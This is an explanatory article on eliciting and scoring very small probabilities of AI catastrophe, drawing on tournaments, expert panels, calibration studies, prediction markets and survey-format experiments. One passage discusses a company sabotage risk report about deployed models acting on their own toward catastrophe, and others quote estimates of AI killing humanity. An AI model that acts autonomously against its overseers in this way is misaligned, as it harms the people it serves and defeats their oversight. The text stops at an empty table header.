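# Eliciting and communicating very small probabilities of AI catastrophe

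## What is a very small probability, and where do such numbers arise for AI?

Researchers, AI companies and governments increasingly ask how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, such as the death of a large part of humanity. No such event has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from how often it occurred in the past. The estimates come from people's judgement instead. Procedures that get a person to state a belief as a number are called elicitation.

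Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the guesses of some well-known AI researchers and writers: 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Probabilities below about 1% are harder to work with than 50% because people rarely get feedback on events that rare, the percentages need decimals, and one misplaced zero changes the answer tenfold.

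### Units for small chances

A probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and people usually state it as a percentage. In a 2022 tournament, the median (middle) estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled forecasters. A much smaller value, 1 in 30 million, serves here as a hypothetical estimate from someone who thinks the risk is negligible.

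The 1-in-X format states a probability as one chance in some number, such as "1 in 30 million". Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 3% gives odds of 0.03/0.97, which is about 0.031, or 1 to 32. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 10. They are 0 for even odds and negative for any event that is less likely than not.

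| Percentage | 1-in-X | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 3% | 1 in 33 | 1 to 32 | −1.5 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 263 | 1 to 262 | −2.4 |
| 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | 1 to 29,999,999 | −7.5 |

When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the odds nearly equal the probability, and each factor of ten in probability changes the base-10 log-odds by about one. The choice of scale therefore affects which estimates look close together. In percentage points, 0.38% is less than 0.4 from 1 in 30 million and about 2.6 from 3%. In log-odds, it is 5.1 from 1 in 30 million and 0.9 from 3%. An answer of exactly 0% can't be placed on the log-odds scale, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is a problem because some people do answer 0%, and they may mean anything from "under half a percent" to "impossible".

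Whether to compare probabilities by their ratio or by their difference in percentage points depends on how they will be used. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, explains the choice in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Ratios matter when someone multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, because a risk ten times as large gives ten times the expected damage. With eight billion people at stake, 3% comes to 240 million expected deaths, 0.38% to about 30 million, and 1 in 30 million to fewer than 300. If someone instead wants to push the risk below a fixed ceiling, such as 5%, the difference in percentage points matters.

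Whichever of these units is used, the usual test of a forecaster's probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of many events will see about one in ten of them occur. The test is much less informative for very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 0.1% was right, there was a 90% chance that none would happen. If the true figure was 1%, ten times higher, there was still a 37% chance, so the forecaster has learned very little. Karger says that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and says of his own field that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

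### The 2022 tournament

The best-known small numbers for AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier tournaments that asked short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects.

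Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, revised them again in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had concluded. At every stage they wrote out their reasons, and the organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Because the organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will answer. This gives people a reason to take the exercise seriously, but it directly measures their knowledge of other people's opinions.

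The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years. Extinction meant that humanity dies out or falls below 5,000 people. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these medians for AI as the cause:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
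|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. The AI experts' figure is 200 times as high, whereas for 2100 it is only about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. In percentage points, the gap is smaller for 2030 than for 2100, and the two groups appear to agree almost completely about 2030. The AI experts' medians come from only about 30 people, compared with 88 superforecasters.

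The XPT gives some evidence that experts don't simply overstate every rare risk. Both groups put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, near 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Karger attributes this agreement to a historical record that both groups could start from. AI has no such record, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

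A risk "by 2100" is hard to compare with everyday dangers, which people usually see expressed as yearly rates. The period from 2022 to 2100 is 78 years. If the yearly risk r were constant, then (1 − r)^78 = 1 − 0.0038, which gives r ≈ 0.000049, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. For numbers this small, dividing 0.38% by 78 gives nearly the same result. The experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,600 a year.

The superforecasters did not believe in a constant rate, however. At 1 in 20,000 a year, the risk over the eight years to the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%, some 400 times what they forecast. Subtracting each median from the next gives a rough estimate of the yearly risk, which is about 1 in 8 million up to 2030, 1 in 70,000 from then to 2050, and 1 in 14,000 for the rest of the century. A yearly average is fine for comparing AI with lightning or car crashes, but it would badly overstate the risk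 these forecasters expected for 2027.

These numbers are also old, since the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT was released. When the first questions came due, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk, so these results do not show that the higher risk estimates were right.

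### Whether the risk is tiny at all

More recent panels have produced much larger figures, partly because they answered different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before revising. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, they gave catastrophic harm within five years an average probability of 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities.

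The Delphi study's 10% is far higher than one in a million, and higher even than the XPT's 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030, but the Delphi and XPT figures do not estimate the same quantity. Much of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The XPT required about 800 million deaths. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel had no forecasting record to check and that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

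The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* allows a fairer comparison because it kept the XPT's threshold of 10% of humanity. In this survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, these estimates rise to 1% and 10%. For a lower threshold, an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%.

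Even when people answer the same question, their estimates can differ by factors of ten or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance, with no deadline, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Experts therefore disagree about whether the risk is tiny, so a method for eliciting very small probabilities must not assume the answer and must make it as easy for a respondent to say 30% as one in a million.

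### Small numbers from worried people

Such a method is needed even if the pessimists are right, because someone who expects disaster can, without contradicting themselves, answer a narrow enough question with a very small probability.

The simplest way to narrow the question is to shorten the period it covers. The AI experts who put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3% put it at 0.02% by 2030. In a later project with 22 participants, which Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, a group of sceptics put the AI risk by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider class of outcomes, including the loss of half the population, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group said 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether AI is dangerous was about how soon the harm would happen.

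The question may instead concern one system. In the same statement, Gaydio reported, Hubinger said that "the risk from present models is low" and that the worry is about a superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself. A year earlier, Hubinger had internally reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report rated the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Worrying about superintelligence is consistent with thinking the risk from present models is low. But the report's phrase could mean 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, and a reader deciding whether such a model should stay on the market would want to know which.

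Small probabilities also arise when a question covers a single scenario, which accounts for only part of the total risk. XPT teams named bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains among the ways AI might kill on a vast scale. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 3%, and assigns a tenth of it to engineered pathogens and a third of that to pathogens made with one particular kind of AI tool. Their probability for that last scenario is 0.1%, though their estimate of the total risk is still 3%.

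Finally, small probabilities arise as estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody makes a serious attempt at mass killing with a model's help, and that safeguards stop 99% of such attempts. The remaining risk is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, a year. If the safeguards stop only 90%, it is 1 in 500. The result is so small largely because of how effective the safeguards are assumed to be, and the Delphi panel expected far less than a hundredfold reduction. Its average estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations in place.

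## Are forecasters calibrated when they say one in a hundred or less?

Some of the AI estimates above are as low as one in a million. Whether to believe them depends partly on how accurate people have been when they gave equally extreme probabilities for things that could be checked. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. Forecasting tournaments and betting markets have since added much larger samples, but very little of the evidence covers probabilities below 1%.

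### Extreme odds and rare causes of death

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often people are right when they feel almost certain. Participants answered two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that their answer was correct. When they said 1, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

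In case people had simply misunderstood probabilities, the psychologists then switched to odds, which also have no upper limit. Participants saw pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, chose the one that kills more Americans, and stated the odds that they had chosen correctly. Up to about 3:1, the stated odds roughly matched the results. Above that they did not, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report:

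| Stated odds of being right | Implied chance of being wrong | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | about 1 in 100 | 27% |
| 1,000:1 | about 1 in 1,000 | 19% |
| 10,000:1 | about 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000:1 or more | 1 in a million or less | 10% |

People who claimed a one in a million chance of error were wrong one time in ten. Their odds were still somewhat informative, since accuracy rose from 73% at odds of 100:1 to 90% at 1,000,000:1. But over that range the stated odds grew ten-thousandfold, while the odds justified by the results grew from about 3:1 to 9:1.

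Almost a quarter of all answers came with odds above 100:1. A twenty-minute lecture on odds and calibration helped only a little. Afterwards, people who gave odds of 50:1 or more were right 83% of the time. The psychologists also offered real bets on such answers. Plous writes that 13 of 19 participants accepted, and that all 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had not waived the losses.

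A 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and others seems to suggest the opposite. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, were told that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year in the United States, and then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones. In a population of a little over 200 million, even the 50,000 car deaths come to about 1 in 4,000 a year, so most of these people were overestimating very small probabilities.

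Both results can hold because participants estimated different quantities in the two studies. In the 1978 study, they estimated how often something happens. People who know the answer only roughly will tend to guess towards the middle of the range, and when a cause kills only a handful of people, there is far more room to guess too high than too low. In the 1977 study, they estimated how likely they were to be mistaken, and their estimates were too low. Relying on memory can cause both errors. Homicides are easy to recall, so participants overestimated how many people die from them, and 30% of participants gave odds above 50:1 to the false claim that homicide kills more Americans than suicide.

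Whether an estimate of AI risk is more likely to be too low or too high probably depends on how the respondent reached it. Someone who says one in a million because an argument has convinced them that AI cannot kill everyone is expressing confidence in their own reasoning, as the 1977 participants did, and their number is more likely to be too low. If someone pictures a vivid disaster and writes 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, they are more likely to overestimate the risk, as people did with tornadoes.

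Evidence at the level of one in a hundred comes from studies of intervals. Someone who gives a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer leaves a 2% chance that the answer is outside it, usually about 1% on each side. Plous describes nearly 15,000 such judgements, in which the answer fell outside the range 32% of the time.

### Tournaments with feedback

Participants in most of these experiments never learned how they were doing. Plous notes that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. Forecasting tournaments give ordinary people the same kind of feedback on their forecasts of world events.

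The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average, people gave the outcome they thought most likely a 65.4% chance, and it happened 63.3% of the time. Working in teams and an hour of training reduced overconfidence from about four percentage points to less than one.

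Forecasts matched outcomes less well at the extremes. Outcomes that forecasters called 95% likely happened 90% of the time. In 7.8% of forecasts the person was absolutely certain, but those outcomes happened only 84% of the time, so outcomes given no chance happened in about one case in six. Forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than forecasts between 86% and 95%, and were especially poor when people made them soon after a question opened. Some forecasters who typed 100% may have meant 98%, but 84% is well below that too.

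The one-in-six rate at which events that forecasters called impossible happened does not generalize beyond the tournament, because the agency had deliberately left out events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Forecasters who claimed certainty were therefore doing so about questions that the agency considered open. On a random sample of unlikely events, such as whether a given small country will invade its neighbour next month, answers of 0% would nearly always turn out right. The selection made the tournament a good test of ordinary forecasting but a poor one of very small probabilities. Moore and colleagues' top band, from 96% to 100%, also groups forecasts with a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong with those that have a one in a million chance.

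### What traders pay for long shots

Prediction markets cover a much larger number of unlikely events. On Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of roughly 5%. Economists have long found that bettors in many markets overpay for long shots, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias.

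Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, study more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and find that low-priced contracts paid out less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees. For comparison, buyers of 5-cent contracts would lose 60% before fees if the contracts paid out 2% of the time. The paper reproduces the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities, as people did with rare causes of death. It also reports some sign that the bias weakened in 2025.

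On Polymarket, the answer depends on how buyers' returns are averaged. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examine purchases below 10 cents in a dataset of 588 million trades up to March 2026. If every contract counts equally, buyers lose 6.3%. If every dollar counts equally, they lose 19%, although the uncertainty runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. If all the contracts on one event, such as those on each candidate in an election, are grouped and each group counts equally, buyers gain 4.1%. Under all three methods, the average pricing error was less than a quarter of a percentage point, but at such low prices that can still be a large fraction of the probability.

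The bias also varies by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find heavy losses on political long shots and no clear losses on sporting ones. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had found the reverse bias in some baseball and ice hockey betting, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling different subjects can hide large differences in calibration. So no single correction would turn a market's 3% into the true probability, least of all for AI.

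Kalshi prices also can't express a chance below 1%, because contracts trade in whole cents from 1 to 99. A trader who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance can bet against it at 99 cents, but would gain at most one cent, before fees, for tying up the money until the contract ends. This matters more for distant events. Bürgi and colleagues cite an older finding that long shots on the InTrade exchange were overpriced when contracts still had a long time to run, which the original researchers attributed to traders' reluctance to wait for their money. With a contract on human extinction by 2100, people who bet on extinction also couldn't collect if they were right.

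### The AI forecasts that came due

The XPT is the only one of these sources in which the same people forecast both AI catastrophe and AI progress. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on them, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the gap between the best and worst groups of XPT participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen.

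The most striking miss was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

One such surprise is modest evidence about which group to trust. The experts gave the result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so a reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should now favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1 (8.6/2.3). The miss alone does not show that the superforecasters' small probabilities are generally too low, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 questions should expect about one of them to come true.

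The AI gold medal in olympiad mathematics is stronger evidence that something was wrong with the superforecasters' view of AI if one already had a plausible alternative in mind. Suppose a reader had put a 10% chance on the superforecasters having badly misjudged the pace of progress, and a 50% chance on gold by that date if they had. After the result, that 10% should rise to about 71%. The superforecasters' low forecasts on three other AI benchmarks are further evidence of misjudgment, but the four misses share a cause, rapid progress in language models, and should not count as four independent surprises. These misses don't establish the probability of extinction, since a person can underestimate how soon AI will do olympiad mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

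Other forecasts that will test calibration have yet to resolve. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

### AI systems as forecasters

If people are unreliable at small probabilities, one alternative is to ask an AI system, which can answer thousands of questions in a day. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says that models have not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small. The comparison concerns average accuracy,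 and a model could match superforecasters on average but still be wrong by a factor of a hundred on the rarest events.

The evidence on confident forecasts is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models on prediction-market questions and found that the best-calibrated one, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. The worst-calibrated model did much worse in those ranges but about as well in the middle. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are overconfident. According to the paper, this is likely because writing out reasoning before choosing "Yes" or "No" often strengthens the answer the model already favored, which moves its probability of "Yes" close to 0 or 1.

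Calibration is worse on questions about technology. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models judged whether future scientific advances were feasible, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points on average. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives 3 to 5 points as the typical gap for superforecasters on other kinds of questions.

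These tests, too, either group all forecasts below 10% together or average over the whole scale. Some people who build forecasting bots also limit the bots' answers to a set range, because a single confident mistake can lose more points than many correct extreme answers gain. This is sensible in a tournament, but it makes the bots useless for distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from one in a million.

### How many questions a check would take

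The gap in the evidence below 1% exists mostly because testing such small probabilities takes so many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 to each of n independent events, and someone suspects that the true chance is lower. If the forecast is right, the probability that none of the events happens is 0.999^n. Rejecting the forecast at the usual 95% level requires that probability to fall below 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000 questions, with no events among them. A forecast of one in a million would require about 3 million.

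The Good Judgment data cover 344 questions over three years. At that rate, 3,000 questions would take 26 years, even if the forecaster gave every one a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Forecasts that are far too low are easier to detect. If a forecaster says one in a million and the truth is 1 in 1,000, an event will occur after about 1,000 questions on average. If the forecaster were right, the chance of any event in 1,000 questions would be only 0.1%, so one event is enough to reject the forecasts. But 1,000 unrelated questions is still far more than anyone has for AI, and AI questions are rarely unrelated, because one unexpected advance can change the answers to dozens of them. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecast after it happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of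 resolved forecasts for testing calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

Weather researchers have enough data to check forecasts of extremes separately. They can add up the probabilities a model gave to record heat across many places and days to get the expected number of records, then divide the number that occurred by that total. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses this ratio as one test of tail calibration. The separate test is necessary because a forecast can pass the standard tests and still be unreliable for extreme events, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains. *Beyond the record* (2026) also warns that good scores over all cases do not show that the tail probabilities are right.

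An analyst could use the same ratio for forecasts of world events, pooling questions with different small probabilities. But the ratio would be a poor test of the smallest ones. In a pool of 1,000 forecasts at 1% and 1,000 at one in a million, the expected number of events is 10.001, and 10 of those come from the 1% forecasts. Even if the one-in-a-million forecasts were a hundred times too low, the total would hardly change.

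### Scores that ignore small errors

Tournaments usually rank people by the Brier score, which the Good Judgment Project also used. For a yes/no question, one common version is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Under either rule, people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the rules differ greatly in how much they penalize mistaken forecasts near zero.

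Take an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss per question is:

| Score | Forecast 1 in 1,000 | Forecast one in a million | Extra loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000999 | 0.001000 | 0.000001 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0079 | 0.0138 | 0.0059 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is one in a million adds only about one millionth of a point to the expected loss on a question. The added loss is the square of the difference between the forecast and the true probability, and that difference is small whenever both are close to zero. A forecaster who wants to climb a leaderboard therefore has practically no reason to spend an hour deciding between the two, and would do better to spend it on a question near 50%.

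The logarithmic score penalises the same error almost 6,000 times as heavily, so it gives people a real reason to get the order of magnitude right. However, the correct forecaster may still have to wait a long time to pull ahead. Each time the event fails to happen, someone who said 1 in a million scores about 0.001 points better than someone who correctly said 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 questions there is a 37% chance that no event has happened, in which case the wrong forecaster leads by one point. When an event does happen, the wrong forecaster loses 13.8 points and the correct one loses 6.9. A forecast of exactly zero incurs an infinite penalty if the event happens, so organisers who use this score have to set a minimum probability or accept that one typing error can ruin a participant's score.

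### Substitutes for waiting

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, pays people according to how closely they predict another group's median answer. If participants cannot agree on an answer in advance, and each expects the others to weigh the evidence carefully, the best way to predict the others' answer is to do the same.

The method relies on careful thought being the easiest way for participants to coordinate, which is doubtful for very small probabilities. A participant who privately believes 1 in 5,000 may expect everyone else to choose a familiar figure such as one in a million, and would then earn more by writing that. Participants who share a mistaken assumption can also predict one another's answers perfectly. And if the organisers measure closeness in percentage points, they will barely penalise large relative errors in small probabilities, as with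 the Brier score. A participant who answers one in a million when the median is 1 in 1,000 would be off by only about 0.1 percentage points. Measuring closeness in log-odds would fix this problem but not the other two.

Organisers can test the reasons behind a small probability sooner than the probability itself by asking near-term questions that depend on the same beliefs and whose outcomes will soon be known. For example, if someone thinks AI catastrophe before 2100 is nearly impossible because progress will soon stall, developments over the next year could show that they were wrong about the stall. Near-term questions are less useful when forecasters disagree about what very capable systems would do once they exist.

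A third check is to ask about events with known frequencies. Slovic and colleagues mention that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir first fills, so a respondent who says 1 in 3,000 is too low by a factor of ten. An organiser can ask thirty such questions in an afternoon and see whether a person's answers tend to be too high or too low. This would identify people who use "one in a million" to mean just "unlikely", as many of the 1977 participants seem to have done. But the deaths study suggests that errors depend on how vivid a danger is as well as how rare, so a person's average error on dams and diseases is a weak guide to correcting their estimate for AI.

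### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks tournaments cannot show skill at forecasting extreme risks. In a 2022 exchange in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo objected to applying results from yes/no questions to quantities such as deaths in pandemics or wars, where a few huge events account for most of the total. For such quantities, they argued, a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting the events that matter, and society should protect itself against ruinous losses without waiting for a reliable forecast.

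A yes/no question about whether deaths will pass a threshold doesn't show how far past it a forecaster expects them to go. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people, and so receive identical scores. If deaths above a threshold K follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities that are occasionally enormous, the average toll once the threshold has been passed is αK/(α − 1), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If one forecaster believes α is 3 and the other believes it is 1.1, the first expects an average of 1.5 million deaths in such a pandemic and the second expects 11 million.

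This part of the objection is much weaker for human extinction, because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, and a yes/no question captures nearly everything about the loss except its timing. It is stronger for the XPT's "catastrophe", which could mean anything from 800 million deaths to eight billion. The other part, that nobody has shown skill at forecasting events this rare, applies fully to both.

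Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, and his colleagues replied that the project was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve soon, not to estimate the probability of extreme disasters. They conceded that it is unclear how much the same training improves judgements about rare, high-impact events. They also pointed out that Taleb's approach needs probabilities too. A government cannot take every precaution against every conceivable disaster, and when it spends money on one and ignores another, it is acting on an implicit view of how likely each is.

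Tetlock's concession fits the evidence above, which includes no test of anyone's calibration at 1 in 10,000 for one-off events. But that evidence doesn't show that nobody can make such forecasts well, since a forecaster who could tell 1 in 10,000 from one in a million would have had almost no chance to prove it. Where people have given extreme odds and then learned the answer, they were wrong far more often than their odds implied. Unless a one-in-a-million estimate for AI catastrophe rests on something firmer than the forecaster's own confidence, a decision-maker can reasonably take it as a sign that the forecaster finds the event very unlikely, but has little reason to rely on its order of magnitude.

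## Does the answer change with the unit in which the question is put?

When researchers changed the form of a question about the probability of AI extinction, the median answer from members of the public fell by a factor of 600,000. A stated probability is of little use if the same person would have given a very different number to the same question in another form.

### The survey of college graduates

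Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who according to Williams came largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then went back to the same sample, showed people ten events with known probabilities, and asked them to fill in X in the statement that extinction had a "1-in-X" chance of happening. The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

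| Median answer, by 2100 | Percentages, no examples | 1-in-X, ten examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

When asked for a percentage, the public gave a median estimate for AI extinction that was about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. When asked for a 1-in-X chance, the public's median was less than a hundred-thousandth of the superforecasters' figure. However, the ratio of the public's median for AI extinction to its median for extinction from any cause hardly changed. It was 40% with percentages and 50% with the 1-in-X question.

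The median could have fallen this far even if most respondents barely changed their answers. Suppose 45 of 100 people first answer 0%, ten answer 2% and the rest answer more, so the median is 2%. If the 45 now answer 1 in 30 million instead of zero, and six of the others join them, the median becomes 1 in 30 million. Yet 49 people haven't changed their answers, and 45 have only put a number on "practically zero".

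The unit and the examples changed at the same time, so the survey can't show which lowered the answers. The respondents were also answering the question for the second time, and some may have thought about it more.

The institute later tried a list without the rarest events. Karger says several people again chose the lowest number on the list. They may be a small share of the sample, but anyone who answers this way will give a higher probability of extinction only because the rarest events have been removed.

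### What the low numbers might mean

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Someone who has just read "1 in 10 million" may give odds in the millions for that reason alone. By the same logic, a question that asks for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. If anchoring accounts for the whole fall, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is good evidence of what respondents believe.

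Many respondents may also have no number in mind, and may simply express their belief that extinction is very unlikely with whatever looks very small in the format they are given. Karger recalls a podcast in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI causes human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she was optimistic, and then that the chance was not zero but maybe 15%. Khan seems to have meant this as a small number, though most people who work with these estimates would call it alarming.

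The most favourable explanation for the low figures is that comparison corrected a mistake. Karger suspects that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Someone who learns that 2% is 6,000 times the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning may realise they never meant a number that large. Karger demonstrated this with Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. So comparisons can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and in this single case the comparison made the estimate much more accurate.

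Knowing the lightning figure helps people estimate the risk from bee stings because the two risks are similar, but the figure contains no information about AI. It can help someone translate a belief about AI into a number, but it can't improve the belief. If the comparison had made that translation reliable, answers should have stayed roughly the same when the list of examples changed, but they shifted among people who chose the lowest number on both lists.

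### Experiments that changed only the answer options

Psychologists had found a smaller version of the same effect in the 1990s, in an experiment that changed only the answer options. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan had 191 people, most of them students, read 32 short descriptions of invented psychiatric patients. For each one, participants judged the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years, whether the patient was dangerous, and whether to force treatment if the patient refused it.

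Half the participants chose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other half had five extra options at the bottom (less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%), and their top option was "greater than 40%".

| | Steps of 10% | Extra small options |
|---|---|---|
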